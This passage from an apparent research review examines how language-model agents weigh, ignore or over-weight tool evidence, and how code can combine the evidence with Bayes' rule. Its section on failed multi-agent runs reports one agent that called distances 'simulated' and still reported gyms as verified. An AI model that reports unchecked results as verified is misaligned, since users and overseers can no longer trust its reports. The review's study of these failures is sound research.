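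Putting the five-result rule in the prompt partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B. Showing the three smaller models their running count of useless results did not make them use it to decide when to stop. Models also misused the counts they had in the coin tests. Reasoning fixed the problem there, but here it made Qwen3-32B quicker to give up regardless of the evidence. With reasoning turned on, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions with a broken tool, up from 11%, but when the tool recovered after two failures, it still answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

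Only part of the rule's benefit came from good timing. Judging by the average gains, running the rule on random signals that marked results useless about as often as the model did achieved about three quarters of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The rule can also make an agent give up too soon. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule lowered success by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. A developer who knows how often a tool fails and how soon it recovers could set a better threshold.

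### Copying a single tool

An agent can defer altogether to a tool that looks authoritative. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a graph neural network as a tool, which classifies an item using the item's features and those of the items linked to it. The models had to assign each research paper to one of 40 categories, using its text and citations.

The 7-billion-parameter agent gave the same category as the tool for 97.6 to 99.2% of papers. Its answers matched the ones it gave without the tool only 17 to 37% of the time. Agreement with the tool averaged 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger agent could make six calls per paper, and one of them would have returned a warning score when the network was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases it made a single call, almost always to get only the predicted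 category.

Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference and argue that it reduces accuracy. For papers whose neighbours mostly share their category, an agent that looked up the neighbours' categories was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the network. But the agents that copied the network did not have this lookup tool. Without the network, they had to rely on their own reading of the text, which was right for 16 to 42% of papers, depending on the group. The network was right for 30 to 71%, so copying it was a good policy on average. The increase in deference with model size is also less of a concern because the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost accuracy when it departed from the network's answers.

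The agent rarely checked the warning score, although Wang and Vemuri did not test how much the score would have helped. They prompted the agents to consult tools, which may have encouraged them to copy the tool results. The results cover only small models from one family.

### Market data that cannot answer the question

Irrelevant evidence can also change what a model does while hardly changing its stated belief. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models, including several large commercial ones, whether an asset's price would be higher some days later, which is close to a coin flip over such short periods. A model could give a forecast, ask to search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The data were in the prompt, so the models made a single decision rather than working in a tool loop.

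The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two real prices and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of real market indicators. In a separate test, Aggarwal also showed the models a full panel of invented numbers. The models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with a short real panel, 37.6% with a full real panel and 36.8% with the invented one.

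The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect in the test with invented numbers, giving a forecast 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast and four never did, although most of the output from one of those four was unreadable.

The models should not have let either panel, real or invented, affect the decision, because neither helps to predict the price. Treating the two alike was not an error, since no model could have detected that the numbers were invented. Seven models asked about cryptocurrencies also made forecasts more often when given more indicators, from 0% of the time with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. Most such indicators are calculated from the same recent prices, so this looks like another case of double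 counting.

Aggarwal counts any forecast as "commitment", even one of 52%, which is close to a coin flip, so the term overstates how confident the models were. If only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full real panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Forecasts were on average 4.7 points from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 with the full panel, so the panel changed whether the models answered much more than it changed what they believed. When Aggarwal told the models to judge first whether the question could be answered at all, they usually said it couldn't, and commitment with the full panel fell to 10.2%.

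### A wrong belief and a belief that goes unused

An agent can also choose badly given what it believes, as GPT-5.5 did without reasoning in the synthetic task described earlier. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, proposed a measure of this failure:

gap = value of the best action, given the agent's belief − value of the action it took, given the same belief

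Suppose an agent earns 10 points for releasing a working bug fix, loses 10 for releasing a broken one and gets 0 for waiting. If it gives the fix a 30% chance of working, it expects to lose 4 points by releasing it. Releasing it anyway leaves a gap of 4 points between the action it chose and the best action given its belief. A second agent that wrongly gives a broken fix a 90% chance of working expects to gain 8 points, so it has no gap when it releases the fix. Better evidence would help only the second agent, because the first doesn't act on its belief.

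The researchers measured the gap in one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and used its moves to infer how it valued each position. The average gap was 0.467 when they made the model move before reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore seemed to improve the link between belief and action, even though the estimated belief about the model's position became less precise.

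These numbers depend on uncertain estimates, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it in positions not used for fitting, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from getting the model's preferences wrong. Asking the model directly about the grid gives simpler evidence. Its preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned, but the accuracy of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The grid was fully visible and nobody altered any tool results, so the study shows that the gap can exist but not how often it explains errors with unreliable tools.

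*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines where larger agents go wrong in practical tasks, such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to check that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two kinds of agent software. In tasks that called for one action, the agent acted before it had all the required evidence in 37.0 to 66.9% of the runs in which it acted. When agents waited for the evidence, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and software.

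When someone else had collected the facts, three agent set-ups correctly judged whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action in at least 95% of the single-action cases. They succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

The researchers then altered the evidence in 43 of these cases for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and GLM-5.2. When a decisive record was unavailable, the agents acted less often but still did so in 46.5 to 53.5% of runs. In nearly all of those runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. In the 22 cases where the researchers could instead make a record contradict the action, doing so reduced the share of runs with an action by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points, a larger drop than when the record was unavailable.

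Agents were unexpectedly less likely to act when the user said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They acted in 22 of 129 runs with this assurance, compared with 66 without it. The assurance may have emphasized that the agents had not seen the record themselves.

Lin and colleagues recorded what agents saw and did, but not what they believed. An agent that issued a refund without the record may have assumed the charge was a duplicate, or may have known it had no proof and issued the refund anyway. To find out which, researchers could pause the agent just before it acts and ask it what it believes in a separate copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did with the search results.

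## Research agents that leave contrary evidence unused

Research agents can make mistakes even when every tool works and nobody has altered the results. An agent that spends thirty steps identifying a compound will usually form a hypothesis early, and a later result may count against it. If the final answer doesn't account for that result, the agent may have given it too little weight. But it may also have never opened the file containing the result, or failed to notice that the result mattered. Or it may not have worked out what its hypothesis predicted, so it couldn't tell whether the result contradicted or supported it. Teaching an agent to weigh evidence better would not fix the other three problems.

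### Unused results in scientific investigations

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent has to carry out a well-defined procedure correctly. In others it has to discover something hidden, for example by adding reagents to a solution to find out which metal ions it contains.

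The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and link related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. They then searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns. In 68% of runs, the agent collected a result and never used it, and in 71% it never revised a hypothesis. A result led the agent to replace a hypothesis in 26% of runs. The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7% of runs.

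| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis revised because of a result | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

These rates can make agents seem to overlook more evidence than they do. A run counts in the first row if it has even one unused result. If an agent overlooked only 5% of its results, 64% of runs with 20 results would have at least one that went unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the three models and also made the most tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused. Every tool reply also counted as evidence under the labelling rules, even a message confirming that a file had been saved. This may be why unused results were more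 common in the domains with a set procedure (82%) than in those with something to discover (60%).

The 26% is likewise a share of all runs, some of which may have contained no refutation, for example because the agent's first hypothesis was right. It therefore doesn't show how often agents gave up a refuted hypothesis. The exact rates are also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives different ones, with revisions of this kind in only 4% of Claude's runs and 1% of GPT-4o's. Experts who reviewed the labels in 25 runs agreed with 95.7% of them, but they checked existing labels instead of assigning their own.

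One published example shows how hard it is to read beliefs from a transcript. GPT-4o was simulating silicon and needed a file describing the forces between the atoms. A tool listed the folder "/potentials/SW" among the available files, and the agent put that path in its script. After three errors and rewrites, the simulation failed because it had lost track of all eight atoms, and the agent suggested that it had heated them too quickly. None of the run's six hypotheses was labeled as revised.

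Ríos-García and colleagues count this as a fixed belief. But the agent's later script used the correct path to a file inside the folder, so it had apparently dropped its first hypothesis without saying so. (Some agent software requires a written record of hypotheses, which would have made the change visible.)

In a clearer failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group and simulated its spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway on the grounds that simulations are approximate. That is a poor reason, because the number of hydrogens follows from the structure, however accurate the simulation is. The agent understood the evidence but may have given it too little weight, or it may have had no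 better candidate when it had to answer.

The agents may no longer have been able to read some of the evidence they left unused, because the software cut older tool results to 100 characters when a conversation grew too long for the model.

The researchers also tested whether agents could recover from someone else's mistakes by having them take over failed runs one or two steps before the end. On the ion and spectroscopy tasks, these agents succeeded at most 12% of the time. They seldom overturned the reasoning they inherited, but in the ion tasks they also had little left to work with because earlier steps had used up some of the sample.

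### Contrary evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began and whether anything contradicted it before the failure became visible.

Contrary evidence appeared in 68 of the runs (72%). Agents acted on it in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. These counts leave out one of the 68 runs. In one of the 19 runs where agents carried on, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

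Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

The 7 runs out of 68 don't show how often agents use contrary evidence, because the sample contains only failures. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 1,000 runs and act on it in 800, and 760 of those 800 succeed. If the other 200 runs all fail, there are 240 failures, and agents acted on the evidence in only 40 of them, or 17%, even though they acted on it in 80% of all runs.

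Some agents also lost the chance to use the evidence. More than half of the 29 runs of the Magentic-One system ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had written. Nobody has checked Claude's labels against those of human readers, although Claude's choice of where the error began was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

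Agents noticed the evidence in at least the 19 runs where they acknowledged it. In the 41 runs where they did not mention it, it is unclear whether they overlooked it or read it and wrongly dismissed it.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

A more direct test is to change the evidence and run the agent again. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice questions that agents can answer by analysing gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different option. They confirmed each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

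With the original data, the Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%. A run counts in the table's last column only if the agent answered correctly at first, followed the reversed evidence, and, when the evidence was missing, either changed its answer or reported that the data could not support one.

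| Model | Correct with the original data | Correct with no data | Followed the reversed evidence | Correct and responsive to both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Agents could give most of these answers from general knowledge, as the results with no data show, so an agent can have a good reason to keep its answer. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a well-established result, and the reversed data are 50 times more probable if that result is wrong. The odds then fall to 99 to 50, or a probability of 66%, so the agent should be much less sure but should not switch.

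This defence is weaker when the question is about the supplied dataset, because the established result may not hold there. A careful agent would also report the conflict, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned one. Still, only 13% of these runs claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal, which suggests that many of these agents had some doubt.

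To test whether prior knowledge was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the original data hardly changed. With the codes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could clearly find and interpret the evidence, so they probably gave too much weight to prior knowledge when the genes had their real names. They may also have examined the data less carefully when they thought they knew the answer.

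Keeping an answer after the evidence for it is removed is a less serious fault. In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". That is reasonable if the data rule out the other options. In 35% of the runs with missing evidence, the Claude agents reported that the data could not settle the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those cases. When they could choose "the provided data are insufficient", they gave the original answer less than half as often, and their accuracy on unedited data stayed the same.

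Ordinary grading would not reveal this. The benchmark that supplied the questions has a fixed answer key, so an agent that ignores a reversal gets full credit and one that follows it gets none. Language model judges given the original key usually made the same mistake, even though they could also read a condensed record of the analysis.

### Working out what each cause predicts

Agents can also fail to use evidence because they don't know what it implies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial organisms, each with a network of 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The genes had invented names, so general knowledge didn't help. An agent could run up to 31 experiments in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes and observed three traits. It then had to name the fault and try to restore the traits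 to normal.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another.

The researchers knew each network, so they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the real fault from other possible faults. Agents chose such experiments 24% of the time, only slightly more often than random choice would (19%). In 91% of the sessions where such an experiment existed, the agent ran at least one before making its diagnosis, but only 30% of those diagnoses were correct. The agents had time to use the evidence, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first informative one. In one session, an agent tested a gene called G008 in three ways. All three results fitted the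 real fault better than they fitted a fault in G008, but 14 experiments later the agent still named G008 as the cause.

This looks like the neglect of evidence that Ríos-García and colleagues describe. Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models records of earlier investigations, with different amounts of help, to find where the problem arises.

| What the model had | Correct answers, from worst to best model |
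|---|---|
| One informative result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |
| Its own investigation | 9–58% |

The models could therefore find the decisive result among about 22 experiments and interpret it when they were given each cause's predictions. Six of the seven also nearly always chose correctly between keeping and changing a hypothesis when they saw a single informative result. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models had to work out for themselves what each cause predicted. They almost always picked one of the two causes instead of answering that the evidence was undecided, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The weakest models did no better than that.

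The predictions matter because the likelihood ratio depends on them. Suppose a trait measures 0.70. If cause A predicts 0.72 and cause B predicts 0.40, the measurement strongly favours A. An agent that can't derive those predictions has no likelihood ratio to apply, so it can't use the measurement to choose between the causes, even if it is good at weighing evidence.

The same experiments did reveal one weighting error. In 43 test cases, the two causes predicted readings that differed by less than the measurement noise. The correct answer was that the result couldn't distinguish between them, but the models gave it only 30 to 53% of the time and otherwise usually chose the cause with the closer prediction. For example, if the predictions are 0.50 and 0.52 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a reading of 0.53 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.17 in favour of the second cause. When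 the models had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it on such evidence in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. An agent could therefore drop a correct hypothesis because of noise, as well as keep a wrong one because it can't tell what a decisive result means.

Calling the evidence "unused" may be unfair to these agents. The researchers knew the full network when they identified the informative experiments, while the agents had to infer it from a few dozen results without knowing its equations. No person or ideal reasoner attempted the task with the same information, so it is unclear how many of the faults the agents should have found. The models reading the full records also had only 1,024 tokens for each response. An agent with more room to reason, or one that could fit a model of the network in code, might do better.

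The agents correctly diagnosed the real cause in 71% of the sessions in which they had pushed it both up and down, but in only 4% of those in which they had pushed it one way. Testing in both directions may make a cause easier to recognise, but agents may also have tested a gene more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

### A correct value in an unopened report

Sometimes an agent has produced the right result but reads the wrong file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The options often differed only in the last digit. In one condition, the tool's reply included the program's report. In another, the software saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents, as many agent systems do with long results.

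PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun the agents' 11,007 simulator calls and find where each agent lost the right answer. The table covers the questions with numerical answers.

| Model and location of the report | Computed the right value | Saw the value, if computed | Answered correctly, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in the reply | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
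| GPT-5.2, in a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1, in the reply | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, in a file | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

When the report was saved to a file, the agents computed the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. Across all questions, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 drop could be due to chance, but its accuracy also fell by 9.4 points when the researchers restarted it from identical completed simulations and changed only where the report appeared. The two Claude models and GPT-5.4 had no clear overall loss.

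The GPT models often did not open the report. Instead, they read a second file they had asked the program to create, which gave the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750.

Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source did. They then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value. The two files agreed, so the agents had no conflicting evidence to weigh. Much of the loss came from choosing the wrong file and copying a number inaccurately. Once told which file to trust, GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as when the report appeared in the reply, but GPT-5.1 was still about five points less accurate.

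### Sixteen results about one hypothesis

Most of these other failures can't occur if a model reads every result and has to state its belief after each one. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way, with prompts instead of a tool loop. Each prompt gave a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a particular cancer cell line, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model then gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The correct answer came from a real experiment that the model did not see.

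The researchers measured the effect of each result as a change in log-odds, in units called decibans:

change = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result / odds before it)

A change of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The changes add up, so the total after 16 results is the final log-odds minus the starting log-odds. On average, every model's total moved towards the truth as results accumulated.

A larger total is not always better. In the drug questions, 88% of the results were inconclusive and more than a third concerned unrelated conditions, so staying near the starting point was often reasonable. Large swings can also cancel out in the total, since a result that triples the odds and another that cuts them to a third add up to zero.

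Igoe and colleagues therefore also checked whether the individual changes were the right size. They grouped the changes by size and measured how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after larger ones, compared with cases that started from a similar belief. They summarised this as a slope, which is 1 if the changes are right on average and below 1 if they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning. With that slope, a result that moves the model from 50% to 91% should on average move it to only 57%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. They ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

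The slopes make most of the models look worse than they are. The researchers sampled one answer after each result, so random variation in a model's stated probability counts as a change that the evidence doesn't justify. One version of Qwen3 avoids this problem because the researchers trained it to output a probability directly, which is always the same for the same prompt. It separated true hypotheses from false ones better than any other model, and in two of the three areas of biology its beliefs moved the furthest in total. But its slope was only 0.41, so its individual changes were still more than twice as large as they should have been. Such overreactions matter because an agent may act after any one of the 16 results.

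This overreaction may be consistent with the studies in which agents left evidence unused, because the same model might change its belief too much when asked about a result and not at all when nobody asks. Igoe and colleagues showed the model each result and asked for a new probability, while the research agents could pass over a result without giving one. Software that does the arithmetic could correct the size of the changes, but only for results that the agent opens and passes on, and only if something supplies the predictions of each hypothesis.

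## Calculating the combined belief outside the model

Ordinary code can add up log-odds without the errors that language models make. In external aggregation, a language model or a test interprets each observation, and code outside the model combines the results using Bayes' rule. Earlier experiments give some reason to expect this to help. Qwen2.5-7B stopped settling on the worse of two peers when it was given scores from an external calculator, and several models weighted coin tosses correctly once they wrote out the sum. But code can only combine the likelihood ratios it is given, so the accuracy of the result depends heavily on where those ratios come from.

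### A running belief about one program

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built around an unmodified language model. The controller stores one number, the probability that the current program is correct, meaning it would pass a full, resource-intensive test suite. Three checks that use fewer resources provide evidence: a syntax check, the problem's public tests, and a second language model that judges the program pass or fail. The design follows *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that Bayesian beliefs belong in the software that directs an agent's tools, not necessarily in the language model itself.

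The belief starts at the share of the model's first attempts that pass the full suite, which ranged from 5% to 96% depending on the model and the benchmark. To estimate how reliable a check is, the researchers ran it on separate programs that they already knew to be correct or incorrect:

P(check passes | program is correct) = (correct programs it passed + 1) / (correct programs it checked + 2)

This is the Beta-Bernoulli rule from the coin tests, and the same formula gives the pass rate for incorrect programs. The two rates supply the likelihood ratio for each result. If the agent rewrites the program, the controller also allows for the chance that the rewrite fixes or breaks it:

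new belief = belief × (1 − chance of breaking) + (1 − belief) × chance of fixing

This example uses invented numbers to show how one update works. Suppose 40% of a model's first attempts are correct. The public tests pass 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds that a program is correct start at 2 to 3. A pass multiplies the odds by 3, which raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

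The controller then compares the value of each possible action. Suppose a correct program earns 100 points, running the full suite deducts 70 and calling the reviewer deducts 5. Running the full suite now would earn 67 − 70 = −3 points on average. Suppose the reviewer approves 80% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. There is a 67% chance that it approves this one, which would raise the belief to 80% and make running the full suite worth 80 − 70 = 10 points. A rejection would lower the belief to 40%, and the agent could stop without losing more points. Calling the reviewer is therefore worth 0.67 × 10 − 5 = 1.7 points, which is better than stopping now.

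After a rejection, the belief is back at its starting value of 40%, but the best action may be different. At the start, the agent could still run checks to gather evidence. Now it has used both, so it has to rewrite the program or stop. A rule based only on the current probability would treat these two situations the same way.

One version of the controller plans up to three steps ahead, and the other plans only one. The one-step version's published formula calculates the value of a check as if the full suite always followed. By the martingale property, the average belief after a check equals the belief before it, so under that formula a check adds a cost and no benefit. In the example above, the reviewer was worth calling only because a rejection would let the agent avoid the cost of the full suite.

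### What the controller gained

Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues tested both versions with six models on nine benchmarks, from short programming exercises to SWE-Bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. They recorded the programs and check results in advance, and the controller chose which to use. The baselines included running the full suite on every program, running it only when a chosen check passed, and two methods in which the model criticises and rewrites its own work. Each policy earned 100 points per correct program, minus its costs.

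The largest gains came on SWE-Bench, where running the full suite subtracted 90 points from the score. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the smaller "Lite" version, both controllers scored 67.3 points per task more than running the suite on every program. But only 21% of Haiku's programs were correct, so running the suite on every program loses about 69 points per task (0.214 × 100 − 90). A policy that stopped immediately and solved nothing would score zero and show about the same gain, but the comparison did not include one as a baseline.

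The same problem affects the broader result. The controllers did best when the full suite cost at least as much as a correct program was worth. At that cost, running the suite has no net benefit even for a program that is certain to be correct, so the best policy is to stop. When the suite cost between a tenth of that value and the full value, relying on the public tests alone often did as well or slightly better. When it cost less than a tenth, running it on everything was best. These results show that comparing costs is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether combining evidence is.

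A separate test is more informative about that. The researchers took runs of another agent, controlled by a language model, and afterwards calculated the Bayesian belief from its tool results. They then scored how well different measures ranked the agent's programs. A measure scores higher if discarding the programs it ranks as least certain leaves mostly correct ones.

| Measure | Medium problems | Hard problems | Average |
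|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the program's text, adjusted for length | 0.156 | 0.578 | 0.367 |
| Model's probability for the program's text | 0.789 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Share of tool results that were successes | 0.842 | 0.747 | 0.795 |
| Bayesian belief | 0.820 | 0.911 | 0.866 |

The belief's average is 0.065 above the next best average, which the paper reports as a 6.5% improvement. This improvement is in ranking and doesn't mean the agent solved more problems. The share of successes is the most relevant comparison because it uses tool results but counts them all equally. Weighting the results by reliability helped a lot on hard problems and hurt slightly on medium ones. The two sets have only 102 and 207 problems, and the researchers used some of these problems to estimate the reliabilities.

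A verdict of "pass" is hard to interpret on its own because the reviewer's measured reliability varies widely. For some models on one bug-fixing benchmark, the reviewer's approval rate was more than 90 percentage points higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones. For other models on programming-contest problems, the approval rate was slightly lower for correct programs, so an approval was weak evidence that the program was incorrect. A developer therefore has to measure reliability again for each new kind of task.

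### Why a fixed number of votes is not a fixed standard

Many systems combine evidence more simply by counting the sources that support a conclusion, perhaps weighting some more than others, and accepting the conclusion if the total reaches a fixed threshold. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows that the standard of proof implied by a fixed threshold changes with the number of sources.

In Wu's design, a model reads one source at a time and fills in a record with four fields:

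- the hypothesis that the source supports, if any
- a reliability category
- the reason for the judgement
- where the evidence came from

The reliability category depends on checks that software can make, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason based on the source's text. Wu avoids asking the model how confident it is because such answers are poorly calibrated. Code can then estimate from past cases how often each category is right.

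Suppose a source supports a hypothesis 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Each supporting source multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A source that had the chance to support the hypothesis and didn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. With a prior of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4. If two of three sources support the hypothesis, then

odds = 1/4 × 4.5² × 1/8 = 0.63, or a probability of 39%

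If two of six do,

odds = 1/4 × 4.5² × (1/8)⁴ = 0.0012, or a probability of about 0.1%

A rule that requires two votes accepts both cases. In general, with k supporting sources out of n,

log-odds = log prior odds + k × log(4.5) − (n − k) × log(8)

If k stays at the required number of votes, each extra source divides the odds at which the rule accepts the hypothesis by eight. The hypothesis is more likely than not only if it has the support of all three sources out of three, at least four out of six, or at least eight out of twelve. More reliable sources make the problem worse, because their silence is stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

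The argument applies only if the absence of a report is informative. If a web page never discusses the question, or the search engine never returned the page, that absence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the standard doesn't drift. An agent's software would therefore have to record whether a tool searched for something without finding it or never searched for it.

Weighted votes can also give more reliable sources too little weight. In Wu's example with three categories of source, a supporting source from the best category should count about seven times as much as one from the worst, but hand-set weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0 make it count only about three times as much. No threshold can correct this, because the votes and the probabilities rank some cases differently.

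Wu proposes adding log-likelihood ratios, including negative ones for informative silence, and discounting sources with a common origin. The discount uses the formula for the effective number of observations, which Wu notes is exact only when the sources are fully independent or fully dependent. Nobody has tested this proposal. Wu's system, which reads conversation records to work out why sales deals succeed or fail, still counts weighted votes. Wu predicts that the system's conclusions will be less accurate when it has more sources, but hasn't checked.

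The only test of separate reading in that system covered 33 cases. Reading the sources separately produced fewer false claims than putting them all in one prompt (77% of conclusions were right, against 65%), but it found fewer of the true reasons (55% against 61%). The two methods had the same overall score, 0.614, which combines these two measures.

### LEAP, one likelihood at a time

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested a fuller version of this approach on forecasts and research questions. An agent first collects evidence from the web. LEAP then turns the evidence into a forecast:

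1. It sets a prior. If the question concerns a number with a reliable history, such as a share price, code calculates the prior from that history. Otherwise the model gives one before it sees any evidence, or the software starts from a neutral one.
2. For each item of evidence, it makes a separate call to the model, which sees only the question and that item. The model describes how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and names the item's original source.
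3. A fixed table converts these descriptions into likelihoods. For example, strong support means that the item had a probability of about 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, which multiplies the odds by 5.7.
4. It repeats each call, ten times in the main tests. The more the model's answers disagree, the closer the software moves the likelihood ratio to 1. This is called shrinkage.
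5. It keeps one item from each source and combines the rest with the prior.

When exactly one answer is correct, LEAP also discounts the second and later items that favour the same answer. When several answers can be correct, it caps each item's log-likelihood ratio at 3.00 for a direct report of the result (a likelihood ratio of 20) and 5.30 for a deterministic checker's verdict (a likelihood ratio of 200). For most items, the table in step 3 sets a lower limit, since strong support has a log-likelihood ratio of only 1.735.

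Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with asking the same model for a forecast in a single prompt that contained all the evidence. They used 347 questions from three public benchmarks. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier score, one prompt | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
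| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

LEAP was more accurate with all five models, but the gain was under three points for three of them. Its probabilities were clearly better for two models, slightly better for one, and about the same or slightly worse for the other two. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026.

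Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using GPT-5.4-mini on 60 of the questions. The first column of results is a combined score for forecast quality. Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident the forecasts were and how often they were right.

| Method | Score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
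| One prompt | 0.651 | 0.184 |
| One prompt, given LEAP's prior | 0.674 | 0.151 |
| Averaging the probabilities implied by each item | 0.681 | 0.112 |
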